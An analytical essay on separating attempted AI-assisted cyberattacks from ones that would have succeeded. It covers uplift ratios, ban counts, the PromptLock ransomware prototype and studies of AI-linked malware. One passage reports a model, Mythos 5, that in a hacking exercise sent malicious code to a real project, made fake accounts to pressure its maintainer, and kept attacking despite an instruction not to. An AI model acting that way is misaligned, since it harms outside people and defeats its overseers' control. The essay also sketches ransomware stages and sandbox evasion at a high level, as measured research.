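# Separating attempted AI misuse from misuse that would have worked

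## What it means to say an attack would have worked

Attempted misuse of AI means using an AI system to try to cause harm, whether or not the attempt succeeds. For example, a man who has just lost his job asks a chatbot for a program that will lock the files on his former employer's computers. The model writes some code. The company that runs the model notices the conversation and bans his account.

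Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish regular reports on people they have caught misusing their systems. The ban in this example establishes only that the man tried to carry out an attack, not that the ban averted one. Nobody has yet checked whether the code runs, whether it would have reached the employer's computers, or whether he could have found an equivalent program with an ordinary web search.

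### Four questions

Judging a case like this means answering four questions:

1. Did someone try?
2. Does the tool work when tested?
3. Would it have succeeded against its target?
4. Did AI make the difference?

The answer to any of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. Suppose the code stops with an error whenever the man runs it. He tried, but he doesn't have a working tool. A working tool is a program or plan that does what its maker intended when tested, whether or not anyone has used it on a victim.

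Suppose instead that the code locks every file on his spare laptop, so he has a working tool. But the employer cancelled his login the day he left, and he has no other way in. A successful attack achieves its goal against a real target, and his code never reached the employer's systems.

Or suppose the login still works, the files lock and the employer pays the ransom, so the attack succeeds. But the man had bought a similar program from a criminal the month before, and used the chatbot's version only because he had it open. Without the chatbot he would have done the same damage on the same afternoon, so AI made no difference.

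Two of the questions are counterfactual, and they are easy to confuse because people use "would have" for both. Whether an interrupted attack would have succeeded depends on what would have happened without the interruption, and whether AI made the difference depends on what would have happened without the AI. The first is hard to answer because we don't know what the man would have done next. He might have taken the error message back to the chatbot and had a working program by evening, or he might have lost interest. Testing the code exactly as it stood on the day of the ban ignores any repairs he would have made, but if we assume he would eventually have fixed everything, we have to count every attempt as a success.

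Risk assessors were separating attempts from success long before chatbots existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) has organisations estimate how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack, once started, is to do harm, then combine the two. For human adversaries, it lists intent, capability and targeting as separate inputs. The man whose code crashes has intent and a target but lacks capability. The guide has no counterpart to the question about AI. Defenders hardly need one, because an employer with locked files has the same problem whoever wrote the program, but the question matters to people deciding what to do about AI models.

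### Measuring the difference AI makes

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the other means available. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as the performance of people working with AI divided by that of people with only conventional tools, such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same kind of ratio to the probability that an attack succeeds.

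Suppose similar people make 100 attempts with conventional tools and 100 with AI, and 2 of the first set succeed and 6 of the second. The uplift is the ratio of the two success rates, which is 3. This ratio describes the group, so it can't show that AI was responsible for any particular success. About two of the six would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI made the difference in any one of them is around 4 in 6, assuming that AI never spoiled an attack that would otherwise have worked. The ratio also doesn't measure scale, since a rise from 2 in a million to 6 in a million gives the same 3. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning flag, because it means that AI has given people an ability they did not have before.

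People can also disagree about the baseline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But "without AI" and "without this company's model" are different comparisons. If the man could have got the same code from another company's chatbot, the uplift from AI in general may be large while the uplift from the model he used is close to zero. A company that sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards, needs to specify which comparison it means.

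### Who holds which evidence

No single party is well placed to answer all four questions. The model provider sees requests and outputs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on evidence about AI-assisted hacking, rates providers' logs as the clearest and most detailed source because they record exactly what a user asked a model to do. In the example, the provider has the man's requests and all the code he received.

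The provider rarely learns the outcome, because it can't see what the man does with the code on his own laptop. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat actors, the people or groups who plan or carry out attacks, typically combine AI with more traditional tools and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of the work, so one provider's logs may cover only part of an operation. If someone downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, and uses it at home, a provider sees none of it.

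A security company is in nearly the opposite position. It has samples (copies of malicious or suspected files) and telemetry (records its software sends back from the machines it protects). It can use these to work out what a file does and which customers' machines it appeared on. It usually can't read the conversation that produced the file, so its analysts have to infer AI's role from traces in the code or the pace of the attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* identifies this inference as the main challenge of the work.

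The victim sees effects such as locked files, missing money, or a stopped service. They are the best evidence of whether an attack succeeded, but most of it stays private. The same essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, and notes that many incidents are never investigated deeply enough to establish whether AI was involved.

Evaluators test models on tasks they choose. Unlike the others on this list, they can repeat a task, change one condition at a time, and compare results with and without AI. However, their tests involve no real attacker or victim. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real-world attack potential, partly because most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack.

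The gaps narrow when an organisation can compare AI model logs with forensic data from real incidents. Google, which runs both AI models and a threat intelligence group, does this, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* Most organisations have only one of these kinds of evidence and have to guess at the rest.

### Four ways of judging success

In sample reconstruction, analysts work out what an attacker built and did from the files, commands and logs left behind. This is good evidence that someone tried, and it can show how complete a tool was. If the traces come from a victim's systems, it can also show whether the attack succeeded. It may reveal that AI was involved, but involvement alone does not show that the attacker needed it.

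Sandbox replay means running a sample on an isolated computer (the sandbox) and watching what it does. This is the most direct way to find out whether a tool works. The result is evidence that the tool would work against its target only to the extent that the sandbox resembles that target, and most targets have staff and defences that a sandbox lacks. Sandbox replay also does not show why somebody wrote a program, because a criminal's program and a researcher's demonstration may do the same thing.

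A red team is a group of experts who play the attacker to test a system or judge a threat. They can say whether a plan is workable and, when nobody could responsibly try it, give an informed opinion on whether it would have succeeded. They can assess uplift only if they also measure what people achieve without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues find that red-team reports rarely include that baseline, and that many exercises stop as soon as the model produces something harmful, before anyone asks what a user could do with it.

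Detection data, which consists of telemetry and detection rates, helps in judging whether an attack would have succeeded because it can show whether a file reached a protected machine and whether the software there recognised it. "Detection rate" can mean either the share of samples that security software flags or the share of security products that flag one particular sample. Neither is the probability that an attack fails. If 60 out of 70 products flag a file, the victim may still be running one of the other ten, and a file that no product flags may be a broken program that could not have harmed anyone.

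None of these methods can show on its own whether AI made the difference. To test that, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an experiment with at least three conditions: people working with their usual tools but no AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition helps identify cases where the person merely passed on the model's output. For the most dangerous tasks, such experiments raise legal and ethical problems, so researchers substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills and then have to argue that the results carry over. Even a very good experiment measures its participants, not the person who attempted the attack.

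### Why a provider can ban on intent alone

A ban establishes little, but providers have good reasons not to wait for more evidence before imposing one. The provider will probably never see the outcome, so waiting for proof of harm would in practice mean never acting. Code that fails today may also work after one more request, which the provider itself would be answering. And wrongly banning a user, who loses an account and can appeal, does less harm than tolerating someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

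Anthropic and OpenAI can ban a user without establishing that an attack would have worked. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who review an actor's activity and methods, and who identify the actor where the evidence allows. This work mostly addresses whether someone tried. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a separate, deeper assessment of real-world risk, which the company reserves for a limited subset of cases and does not require for a ban.

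*Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse that builds up over several sessions, argues that stated intent is a poor signal because users can claim any purpose they like. It proposes separately tracking what a user has acquired the ability to do, so someone with an innocent explanation might still set off an alarm because of what they have assembled. This seems a sound argument for watching capability as well as intent, but it gives no reason to keep serving a man who has said that his program is for a harmful purpose.

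### Why a count of bans does not measure risk

Adding up account bans causes problems. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 on its Transparency Hub, a page of enforcement figures. Later updates reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026). The last figure is nearly eight times the one for the previous six months.

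Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million bans or explain the rise. The total includes people who broke the company's terms of service or its rules on which regions it serves, so some unknown share of them never tried to harm anyone. The appeal figures offer only a hint. Appeals came to about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% (1,700 of 52,000) to almost 11% (42,000 of 398,000). That increase could mean that the company banned people more broadly and caught more innocent users, or that its reviewers became more lenient.

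Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe how a raw count of incidents combines how readily people observe and report them, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A ban count has the same problem, because it rises when a provider gains users or improves its detection, even if each user is no more dangerous than before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, includes company disclosures in its incident index and lists investment in detection among their biases. A ban count also omits the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, and expected harm depends on both.

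A low count of bans isn't reassuring either. Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm, and providers can't ban people for misuse they can't see. If the man in the example responds to his ban by downloading an open-weight model and finishing the program at home, the count has gone up by one but the employer is no safer. If he had used the downloaded model from the start, he wouldn't have been counted at all.

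## PromptLock, a research prototype taken for criminal ransomware

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET found an unusual example on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many security products scan it. The program contained written instructions for an AI model, which produced the harmful code while the program ran. ESET named it PromptLock.

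ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The company added that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks, and thought the program was a work in progress or a proof of concept (a program that shows something can be done). In a press release on 27 August, ESET also called it a proof of concept, but insisted that the threat was very real.

ESET updated its announcement on 3 September, after researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering had contacted the company because the prototype in their new paper closely resembled the PromptLock samples. The university confirmed that its team had written the code. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the work, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded its program to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had come across it without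 knowing its academic origins. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of those origins two days after its announcement, so it may have known for several days before the update.

ESET wrote that the news from the university supported its belief that PromptLock was not fully operational malware (malicious software). It maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

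### Who mistook it for what

Some later accounts overstate ESET's mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET judged the files to be functional ransomware developed by malicious actors. But in its own statements, ESET doubted from the start that the program was finished, left open what its maker intended, and never wrote that criminals had used it.

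Still, ESET presented the find as a sign of what malicious use of AI could do for ransomware, and it didn't suggest that a university might have made it. Anyone who read only the headline had good reason to think criminals had started using AI ransomware. Raz told CyberScoop that the coverage spread so widely because people had presented the program as "in the wild", security jargon for malware being used against real victims.

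ESET's description of PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware is correct if ransomware means a type of program, because PromptLock could lock files regardless of who wrote it, but not if the word means a tool that criminals use for extortion, because PromptLock was a research prototype. People who compile lists of threats tend to use the first meaning, and in November 2025 Google counted PromptLock among five malware families that use AI.

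The machine-written entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s monitor of AI incidents, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), classifies PromptLock as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had occurred. This distinction is useful, but it only separates harm from no harm. A criminal attack that failed at the last moment would also be a hazard, and we would learn far more from it about what criminals are doing. The entry also calls the threat "imminent", which seems too strong for a program that, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, won't function outside a laboratory.

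SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* points out that hackers were already using AI in extortion attacks when the prototype came to light. The correction means only that PromptLock isn't evidence of such attacks.

### What ESET could learn from the files

ESET listed seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows. Analysts can learn a lot from a file like this without running it. ESET worked out that the program could search a computer, copy files out and encrypt them, and identified the AI model it relied on. Analysts usually have to guess at AI's role from the style of the code, but this program contained its instructions to the model and could not work without them.

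The same design made it harder to work out whether the attack would succeed. The model writes the harmful code afresh on each run, so an analyst could read the maker's prompts in the file but not the code the model would produce from them.

ESET thought PromptLock might be able to destroy data, but that its maker had apparently not implemented this yet. In the university's tests, however, the program destroyed files in nearly every run that called for it. Either the uploaded files came from a different version, or the function was hard to recognise in a program that leaves most of its code to be written later.

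The files did not reliably show who had made the program. According to CyberScoop, ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it. The uploader may not have been the author, since victims and security analysts also upload samples.

It was also impossible to tell from the files whether their maker was a criminal or a researcher. iTnews reports that the team had not clearly marked the upload as academic work. The paper states that the team released no usable ransomware samples, but the team had put copies where security companies look for new malware.

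A file on VirusTotal shows only that somebody had a copy, so ESET needed evidence from outside the sample, such as telemetry or a victim's report, to find out whether anyone had deployed PromptLock. ESET's statement that it had not seen the program in actual attacks was the right kind of evidence. The statement covered only the attacks ESET could see, but it turned out to be correct.

The detection rate did not show whether PromptLock was a real threat. Raz told CyberScoop that the program evaded all the major antivirus vendors when the team uploaded it. This suggests that the scanners didn't recognise this kind of program, but nobody was in danger from it. A scan of an uploaded file is also easier to evade than security software on a protected computer, which can monitor what a program does as well as check what it looks like.

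### The controlled tests

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that carries out an attack in four stages with no human operator. The program surveys the machine, picks out files that look valuable, then steals, encrypts or destroys them, and finally writes a ransom note. At each stage an AI model makes the decisions or writes the code.

The team tested the program on three kinds of machine: a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. For each, they prepared ten collections of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in every collection. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, one six times the size of the other. Because the researchers had planted the sensitive files, they knew which ones they were and could score the program's results, which ESET could not have done.

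Both models nearly always chose the action the researchers expected for each machine. The table lists the smaller model's result first in each pair.

| Test machine | Action | Runs in which the action worked | Sensitive files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Theft | 50% / 70% | 78% / 83% |
| Company server | Encryption | 80% / 90% | 72% / 78% |
| Industrial controller | Destruction | 90% / 100% | 38% / 48% |

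Averaged over the two models, encryption worked in 85% of runs and destruction in 95%. The paper gives an average of 65% for theft, but the two models' rates of 50% and 70% average to 60%, so one of these figures may be an error. Across all three machines, the smaller model found 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. Raz and colleagues argue that finding six or seven files out of ten may be enough to do serious damage. That seems reasonable for a home computer full of tax returns, but less so for the controller, where the program missed more than half of the sensitive files.

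The smaller model's encryption ran successfully eight times on the company server, but only one of the eight results was correct when the researchers checked them against the published standard for that encryption method. The larger model's encryption was correct every time. Raz and colleagues think that an attacker could have coped with most of the errors, but that in rare cases the encryption would have been weak or the files impossible to recover. Victims have little reason to pay an extortionist who can't restore their files. The samples that ESET found used the smaller model.

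The scoring of the search for sensitive files has a similar problem. The paper says a run succeeds at this step only if the model finds all ten files, but it reports 100% success for the larger model on the controller, where the model found fewer than half of them. Perhaps the 100% counts runs in which the model produced a usable list, regardless of which files were on it. The share of files found is more informative.

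The models also refused some requests. The larger one often would not help read the contents of sensitive files, and on the company server that step succeeded in only 10% of runs. The refusals did not stop the attack, because the program could go on to the next stage without the contents. In one closely monitored run, the program found nine of the ten sensitive files and encrypted all nine even though the larger model had refused to help read them. The ransom note was less personal because it could not draw on what the files contained.

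### Which questions the tests answer

The second of the four questions is whether the tool works. On the machines tested, it mostly did, especially with the larger model. PromptLock would not function on a victim's computer, but it still counts as a working tool because its makers intended it to work in a laboratory.

PromptLock involved no attempted misuse, because nobody was trying to cause harm. It is the reverse of the case of the man whose code crashed, who intended harm but had no working tool.

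The tests can't establish whether an attack would have succeeded, because they had no real target and started partway through. The researchers assumed that the program was already running on the victim's machine and could reach an AI model. They left out breaking in, getting past security software, spreading to other computers, and negotiating a ransom. A real attack can fail at any of these points. The tests also involved no staff who might notice something odd, restore the files from a backup, or refuse to pay.

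The researchers worked under easier conditions than a criminal would. They could reset a machine after a bad run, whereas someone attacking a company may get only one chance and has to worry about getting caught. But a determined criminal could step in when something went wrong, which the tests did not allow. The success rates could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real attacks, but they are more likely to be too high because defences were missing from the tests.

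It is also unclear whether AI made the difference, because the tests had no comparison without AI. Raz and colleagues calculate that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at commercial prices, and argue that AI could replace the skilled teams behind traditional ransomware. But a professor's team of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers built the program, and the $0.70 does not include their work. NYU Tandon's notice describes attacks that require no coding knowledge, but the tests did not include anyone who lacked that knowledge.

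Criminals who can't program can also rent ready-made ransomware. The paper describes gangs that offer it and reports that one of them, LockBit, accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022. To show uplift, an experiment would have to find that people do better with the AI program than with a rented one. Cheap runs might matter more for scale, if they made it worth attacking victims who are now too small. That is plausible, but the tests did not measure it.

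### Why a quiet run proves little

If a program encrypts files in a sandbox, analysts know that it can do so under those conditions. They learn much less if it does nothing, because it may be broken or may need something the sandbox lacks. PromptLock would do very little in a sandbox with no connection to a suitable AI model, because it relies on the model to write the harmful code.

Some malware also stops on purpose if it detects that it is in a sandbox. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, studied 334 malware samples that existing tools had flagged as evasive in this way. They ran each sample normally, then used AI models to help get past its checks and ran it again. In the second run, 264 samples (79%) showed at least one kind of behaviour that had not appeared in the first.

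The researchers chose samples that were already under suspicion, so the result doesn't mean that 79% of all malware hides from sandboxes. The figure also pools the results of 16 set-ups, each with up to three rounds of attempts. The best single set-up succeeded with only 92 samples, or 27.5%, so an analyst using only that set-up would have missed most of the hidden behaviour. New behaviour also isn't always harmful. The most common kind, which appeared in 109 samples, was a query about the computer's settings, which does no damage by itself.

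The other 70 samples remain ambiguous. Some may have had no further behavior to observe, while others may have had checks that none of the set-ups could handle. Each run also lasted at most 200 seconds, so a program that waited longer would have looked inactive.

Even when a program does act, the sandbox may not record it clearly. In the monitored PromptLock run, the instruments recorded little unusual activity while the program encrypted nine files. The researchers knew about the encryption because they collected the files afterwards and compared them with the ones they had planted. An analyst who had only the activity records could easily have concluded that nothing significant happened.

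### What repeated runs add

A single replay is especially weak evidence about a program whose code changes every time it runs. With the smaller model, PromptLock's encryption succeeded in eight of ten runs on the company server. An analyst who tried it once would have had a one in five chance of concluding that it didn't work. Repeating the run gives a success rate, and changing one condition between runs can show what that rate depends on.

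The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated an incident in which no human attacker took part. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task from just before the malicious submission, with a simulator in place of the internet, and varied the information given to the model. Mythos 5 kept attacking in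 every run they observed, even after 16 changes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Across 100 new scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with between 0% and 32% for seven other models. These rates measure attempts rather than successes, because the simulator made up the replies that the models received. Some of the newer models also suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which may explain part of their lower rates.

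## How many AI-linked malware samples reached a victim

Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, searched customers' records for 405 malware samples with some link to AI. According to its report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), only 12 of the samples (3.0%) turned up on customers' computers, and the company's software raised alerts for all 12.

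Unit 42 didn't count attempted attacks, so its figures can't give a success rate for AI malware. Many of the other 393 files look like research code or security tests, which nobody aimed at a victim. The count therefore doesn't show that AI malware mostly fails, as SecurityWeek claims in its headline, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

### How Unit 42 counted

The team gathered samples from VirusTotal, published research, and reports from WildFire, Palo Alto's own sandbox service. It accepted any file in which AI was a working part of the program, helped deliver it, or merely appeared in its branding. So the collection includes ransomware that an AI model helps run and cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI is "ChatGPT" in the filename.

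The team searched several sets of customer records for each sample's hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. It found 12 of the 405 samples in records from the software on individual computers, which covered December 2024 to June 2025 and excluded test accounts. It found about 15 to 20 among the files that customers' firewalls and computers sent to WildFire for analysis from June 2024 to June 2025. The team then looked for alerts and found them for all 12 samples on customers' computers. Unit 42 adds that the company's products blocked every sample that was on its way to a customer.

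Unit 42 also writes that it found no evidence of the remaining 97% reaching a customer's computer or passing through a customer's firewall. This doesn't quite fit its own figures. If customers' systems sent in at least 15 of the samples, and only 12 appeared on protected computers, then at least three others reached a customer's firewall.

### The 12 samples that turned up

The 12 files belong to five malware families (groups of programs that share code or a purpose) and appeared at organisations in three countries.

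The largest family is FunkSec ransomware, which several research teams think its developer wrote partly with AI. Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight files, and the total comes to 12 only with eight. The developer built the variants within six days in January 2025, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. That seems weak evidence, because any programmer can produce several versions a day by making small changes.

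The other four families contributed one file each, and their links to AI are mostly thinner:

- Recipe Lister is a fake recipe app that gives attackers a way into the computer. Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" but doesn't explain what it has to do with AI.
- Oyster, another program that lets attackers in, came inside a fake Dropbox installer. Unit 42 writes that attackers use AI to produce this sort of delivery code, without showing that these attackers did.
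- Rhadamanthys steals information. Earlier reporting had linked this sample to a chain of infection that used AI at another stage.
- The last file poses as part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included it because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait.

If we count only FunkSec, the number of AI-written samples on customers' computers falls from 12 to eight. We can't turn that into a percentage of AI-written malware because the 405 also includes files that only borrow an AI brand, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many.

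A count of samples also doesn't show how far each one spread. Recipe Lister was a single file, but it appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer.

### What the missing samples were

Unit 42 sorts the other 97% into three groups. The largest is code published to demonstrate a technique. Some of it contains a ransom demand with a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money. Many of these programs target only the machine they run on or a private network, and many were uploaded only once, by a university or a security research organisation.

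Another group of samples comes from companies testing their own defences. They upload AI malware they have read about to see whether their software catches it, often sending the same file several times in a short period during office hours.

The third group is ordinary malware that poses as a well-known AI product but makes no meaningful use of AI. Unit 42 points out that these files are a real threat to people who download them.

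We wouldn't expect to find research code and test uploads on customers' computers, however well the programs work. PromptLock encrypted files in most of its laboratory runs, but it would still count here as a sample that never reached anyone. Its absence from the records doesn't mean an attack failed, since nobody attempted one with it.

The makers of the fake AI products did want victims, and they may have found some among people who don't use Palo Alto's software. Someone who downloads a fake chatbot app at home probably doesn't have corporate security software on the computer.

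The sorting also involves some guesswork, because a company that uploads a file to test its defences may not have written it, and a criminal may already have used it. Unit 42 doesn't give the size of any group, so we can't say what share of the 393 files had a real target.

### What the search could have missed

The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, 14 months before Unit 42 published. PromptLock came to light two months after the records end. Unit 42 doesn't say when its samples first appeared, so some may be too new to be in the records.

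The records also cover only one company's customers, and a hash matches only an exact copy. If an attacker changed a program slightly before sending it out, the search would miss the new version, even if Palo Alto's software blocked it. This could easily happen, since FunkSec's developer made at least seven versions in a week.

A more basic limit is that the collection could include only files that somebody had already identified as malware and linked to AI. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, warns that AI assistance is often invisible in telemetry and that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can show. If an attacker writes a program with a chatbot and removes the obvious traces, analysts will file it with ordinary malware, and if nobody notices the program, there will be no sample to search for.

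Unit 42 doesn't report how often ordinary malware turns up in records like these, but *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) offers a rough comparison. The paper checks files collected from VirusTotal over about a year, up to December 2021, against the records of a large security company. Those records contained 1.8% of the files that at least one product had flagged, and 1.2% of those that at least four products had flagged.

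By that standard, 3.0% isn't low. A tiny overlap between VirusTotal and customers' computers seems normal for malware in general, so it isn't evidence that AI-linked malware is especially weak. I also wouldn't conclude that AI-linked malware reaches more people than other malware, because the two studies differ in the company, the years and how they chose files.

A collection that draws on VirusTotal will also miss much of the malware that reaches real computers. The same researchers checked a million files that the security company had detected as malicious but that hadn't appeared in their VirusTotal data, and found that VirusTotal had never received 89% of them.

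### Why 12 out of 12 is weak evidence

Catching all 12 files doesn't show that a security product would catch nearly all files of that kind. A product that misses 22% of them has a 78% chance of catching any one file and about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of catching 12 in a row. So even if the 12 files were a random sample and independent of each other, the result wouldn't rule out a miss rate of 22% at the usual 95% confidence level.

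The files aren't independent, because at least seven of them are versions of one program, and software that recognises one version will probably recognise the next. If we count the five families instead, the same calculation gives a miss rate of up to about 45%. The 9,600 alerts for Recipe Lister add little evidence, since they mostly show the software catching the same file repeatedly.

The samples were also not chosen at random. They come from a list of files already identified as malware, and the next attacker may use a program that nobody has seen. Neither calculation accounts for this, so 22% and 45% both understate the uncertainty.

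Unit 42 searched for each file separately from the alerts, so it could in principle have found a sample that sat on a customer's computer without setting off an alert, but it found none. It also reports that Palo Alto's existing methods were enough to catch all 12 samples. These findings are reassuring about these programs on these computers, although they come from the company that sells the security software.

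Unit 42 goes further and argues that AI changes how attackers write malware, but not how it executes. That fits FunkSec but not programs such as PromptLock that call an AI model while they run. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as doing so.

### Blocked here, perhaps not elsewhere

When security software blocks a file, nobody finds out what the file would have done next. It might have failed anyway, or succeeded on a less protected computer. FunkSec is a useful case because there is evidence about it from outside Palo Alto's customers.

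Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, counted 113 FunkSec victims on the gang's own website. Zezula works for Gen, the company behind Avast antivirus. His colleagues built a tool that unlocks files locked by FunkSec and worked with the police to help victims recover their data, which strongly suggests that FunkSec had locked some victims' files. Zezula's reference sample is also one of the 12 on Unit 42's list, so Palo Alto blocked a program that very likely harmed other people.

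However, Zezula also reports that FunkSec samples "mostly fail to work". Some of the files that Palo Alto blocked might have done nothing even on an unprotected computer, so we can't tell from a block whether Palo Alto's software prevented any harm.

The figure of 113 victims is also uncertain. Zezula thinks the gang began by stealing data and threatening to publish it, and started locking files only later, so the ransomware may never have reached some of the 113. Check Point's *Meet FunkSec* says the gang listed over 85 victims soon after it appeared in late 2024, but that much of the data it published came from older attacks by other people. Around the same time, The Record reported that none of the companies named on the gang's site had publicly confirmed an attack. Victims often keep quiet, so this doesn't prove that the gang invented them. FunkSec probably had some successful attacks,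 but the published evidence doesn't show how many.

*AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports an interview in which two analysts at the security company Expel similarly suggest that the result depends on the target. Marcus Hutchins said that he had tried to get malware out of AI models while posing as someone with no experience, and had mostly got programs that didn't work. His colleague Aaron Walton said that AI-written malware may work where no detection is in place. These are experts' impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a business with no security software shouldn't be much reassured by Unit 42's 12 out of 12.

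### Google's five families

Nine months before Unit 42's study, Google published evidence that some AI malware was already in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five families, three marked as "observed in operations" and two as experimental. Two days after Google's report, Paul Shread, a reporter at the security news site The Cyber Express, looked up the hashes on VirusTotal and published the share of products that flagged each family. His figures often appear alongside Google's list.

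| Family | Type of program | Google's status | Products that flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Remote control | Observed in operations | 20 of 62 (32%) |
| PromptFlux | Installer for other code | Experimental | 23 of 62 (37%) |
| PromptLock | Ransomware | Experimental | 50 of 72 (69%) |
| PromptSteal | Document theft | Observed in operations | 47 of 72 (65%) |
| QuietVault | Password and login theft | Observed in operations | 29 of 62 (47%) |

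We can learn almost nothing from the detection rates about which programs were dangerous. PromptLock is the most widely flagged of the five, though nobody used it in an attack, and FruitShell, which attackers did use, is the least flagged. PromptFlux, which Google says can't yet compromise a victim's computer, has a detection rate between those of FruitShell and QuietVault.

Detection rates also change over time. By November 2025, 50 of 72 products flagged Shread's sample of PromptLock, a program that its makers say evaded all the major antivirus vendors at first. Security companies had learned about the program from the news in the meantime, though the program itself was no worse. Shread took his figures after Google had published the hashes, so they don't show how many products would have detected each program when an attacker first used it.

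When few products flag a program on VirusTotal, the others might still have blocked it on a user's computer. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) points out that VirusTotal uses command-line versions of security products, which differ from the desktop versions most people have. VirusTotal advises against using its results to compare products.

Google's label "observed in operations" is also limited, because it means that attackers used a program, whether or not they succeeded. In the best-documented case, Google identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PromptSteal against Ukraine in June 2025. Google calls this its first sighting of malware that queries an AI model during a live operation. It says the program collects documents and sends them to the attackers, but doesn't say how many victims lost any.

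The press read Google's report in opposite ways, with Axios running the headline *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) and ITPro running *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*. Both headlines have some basis, because attackers had started to use malware that calls an AI model, but the examples were few and often unfinished. Some of the confusion also comes from the way companies announce their finds. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* says that many supposed firsts are narrow research demonstrations with unclear real-world effects.

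### Arctic Wolf's 22,000 files

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware collections for traces of AI, such as emoji in the code or comments that read like a tutorial. Between February 2025 and February 2026 it found 22,331 matching files, about 55 times as many as Unit 42 had collected.

Arctic Wolf counted files that matched a pattern, whether or not they had ever reached a victim. Emoji in a common kind of Windows script accounted for 30% of the matches, more than any other pattern. People also put emoji in scripts, so some of these files may have been written without AI. About 8% of the files contained signs of calling an AI model while running, as PromptLock does.

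When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39% had no detections from traditional antivirus products. Arctic Wolf suggests that these files were new or built to avoid detection, but some may have been harmless or broken. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* found that 53% of files had no detections on their first scan, including many ordinary, harmless programs.

Arctic Wolf manually analyzed only 92 of the files in detail. Some samples couldn't run. Others were well made, including NyxStealer, a password stealer that its developers offer to criminals as a service and have developed through six generations. A few samples contained working channels for receiving stolen data, which suggests that their makers were ready to use them. Arctic Wolf could link roughly 310 files, about 1.4% of the total, to known attackers or campaigns. The rest came from unknown or less skilled people, and we don't know whether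 anybody tried to use most of those files on a victim.

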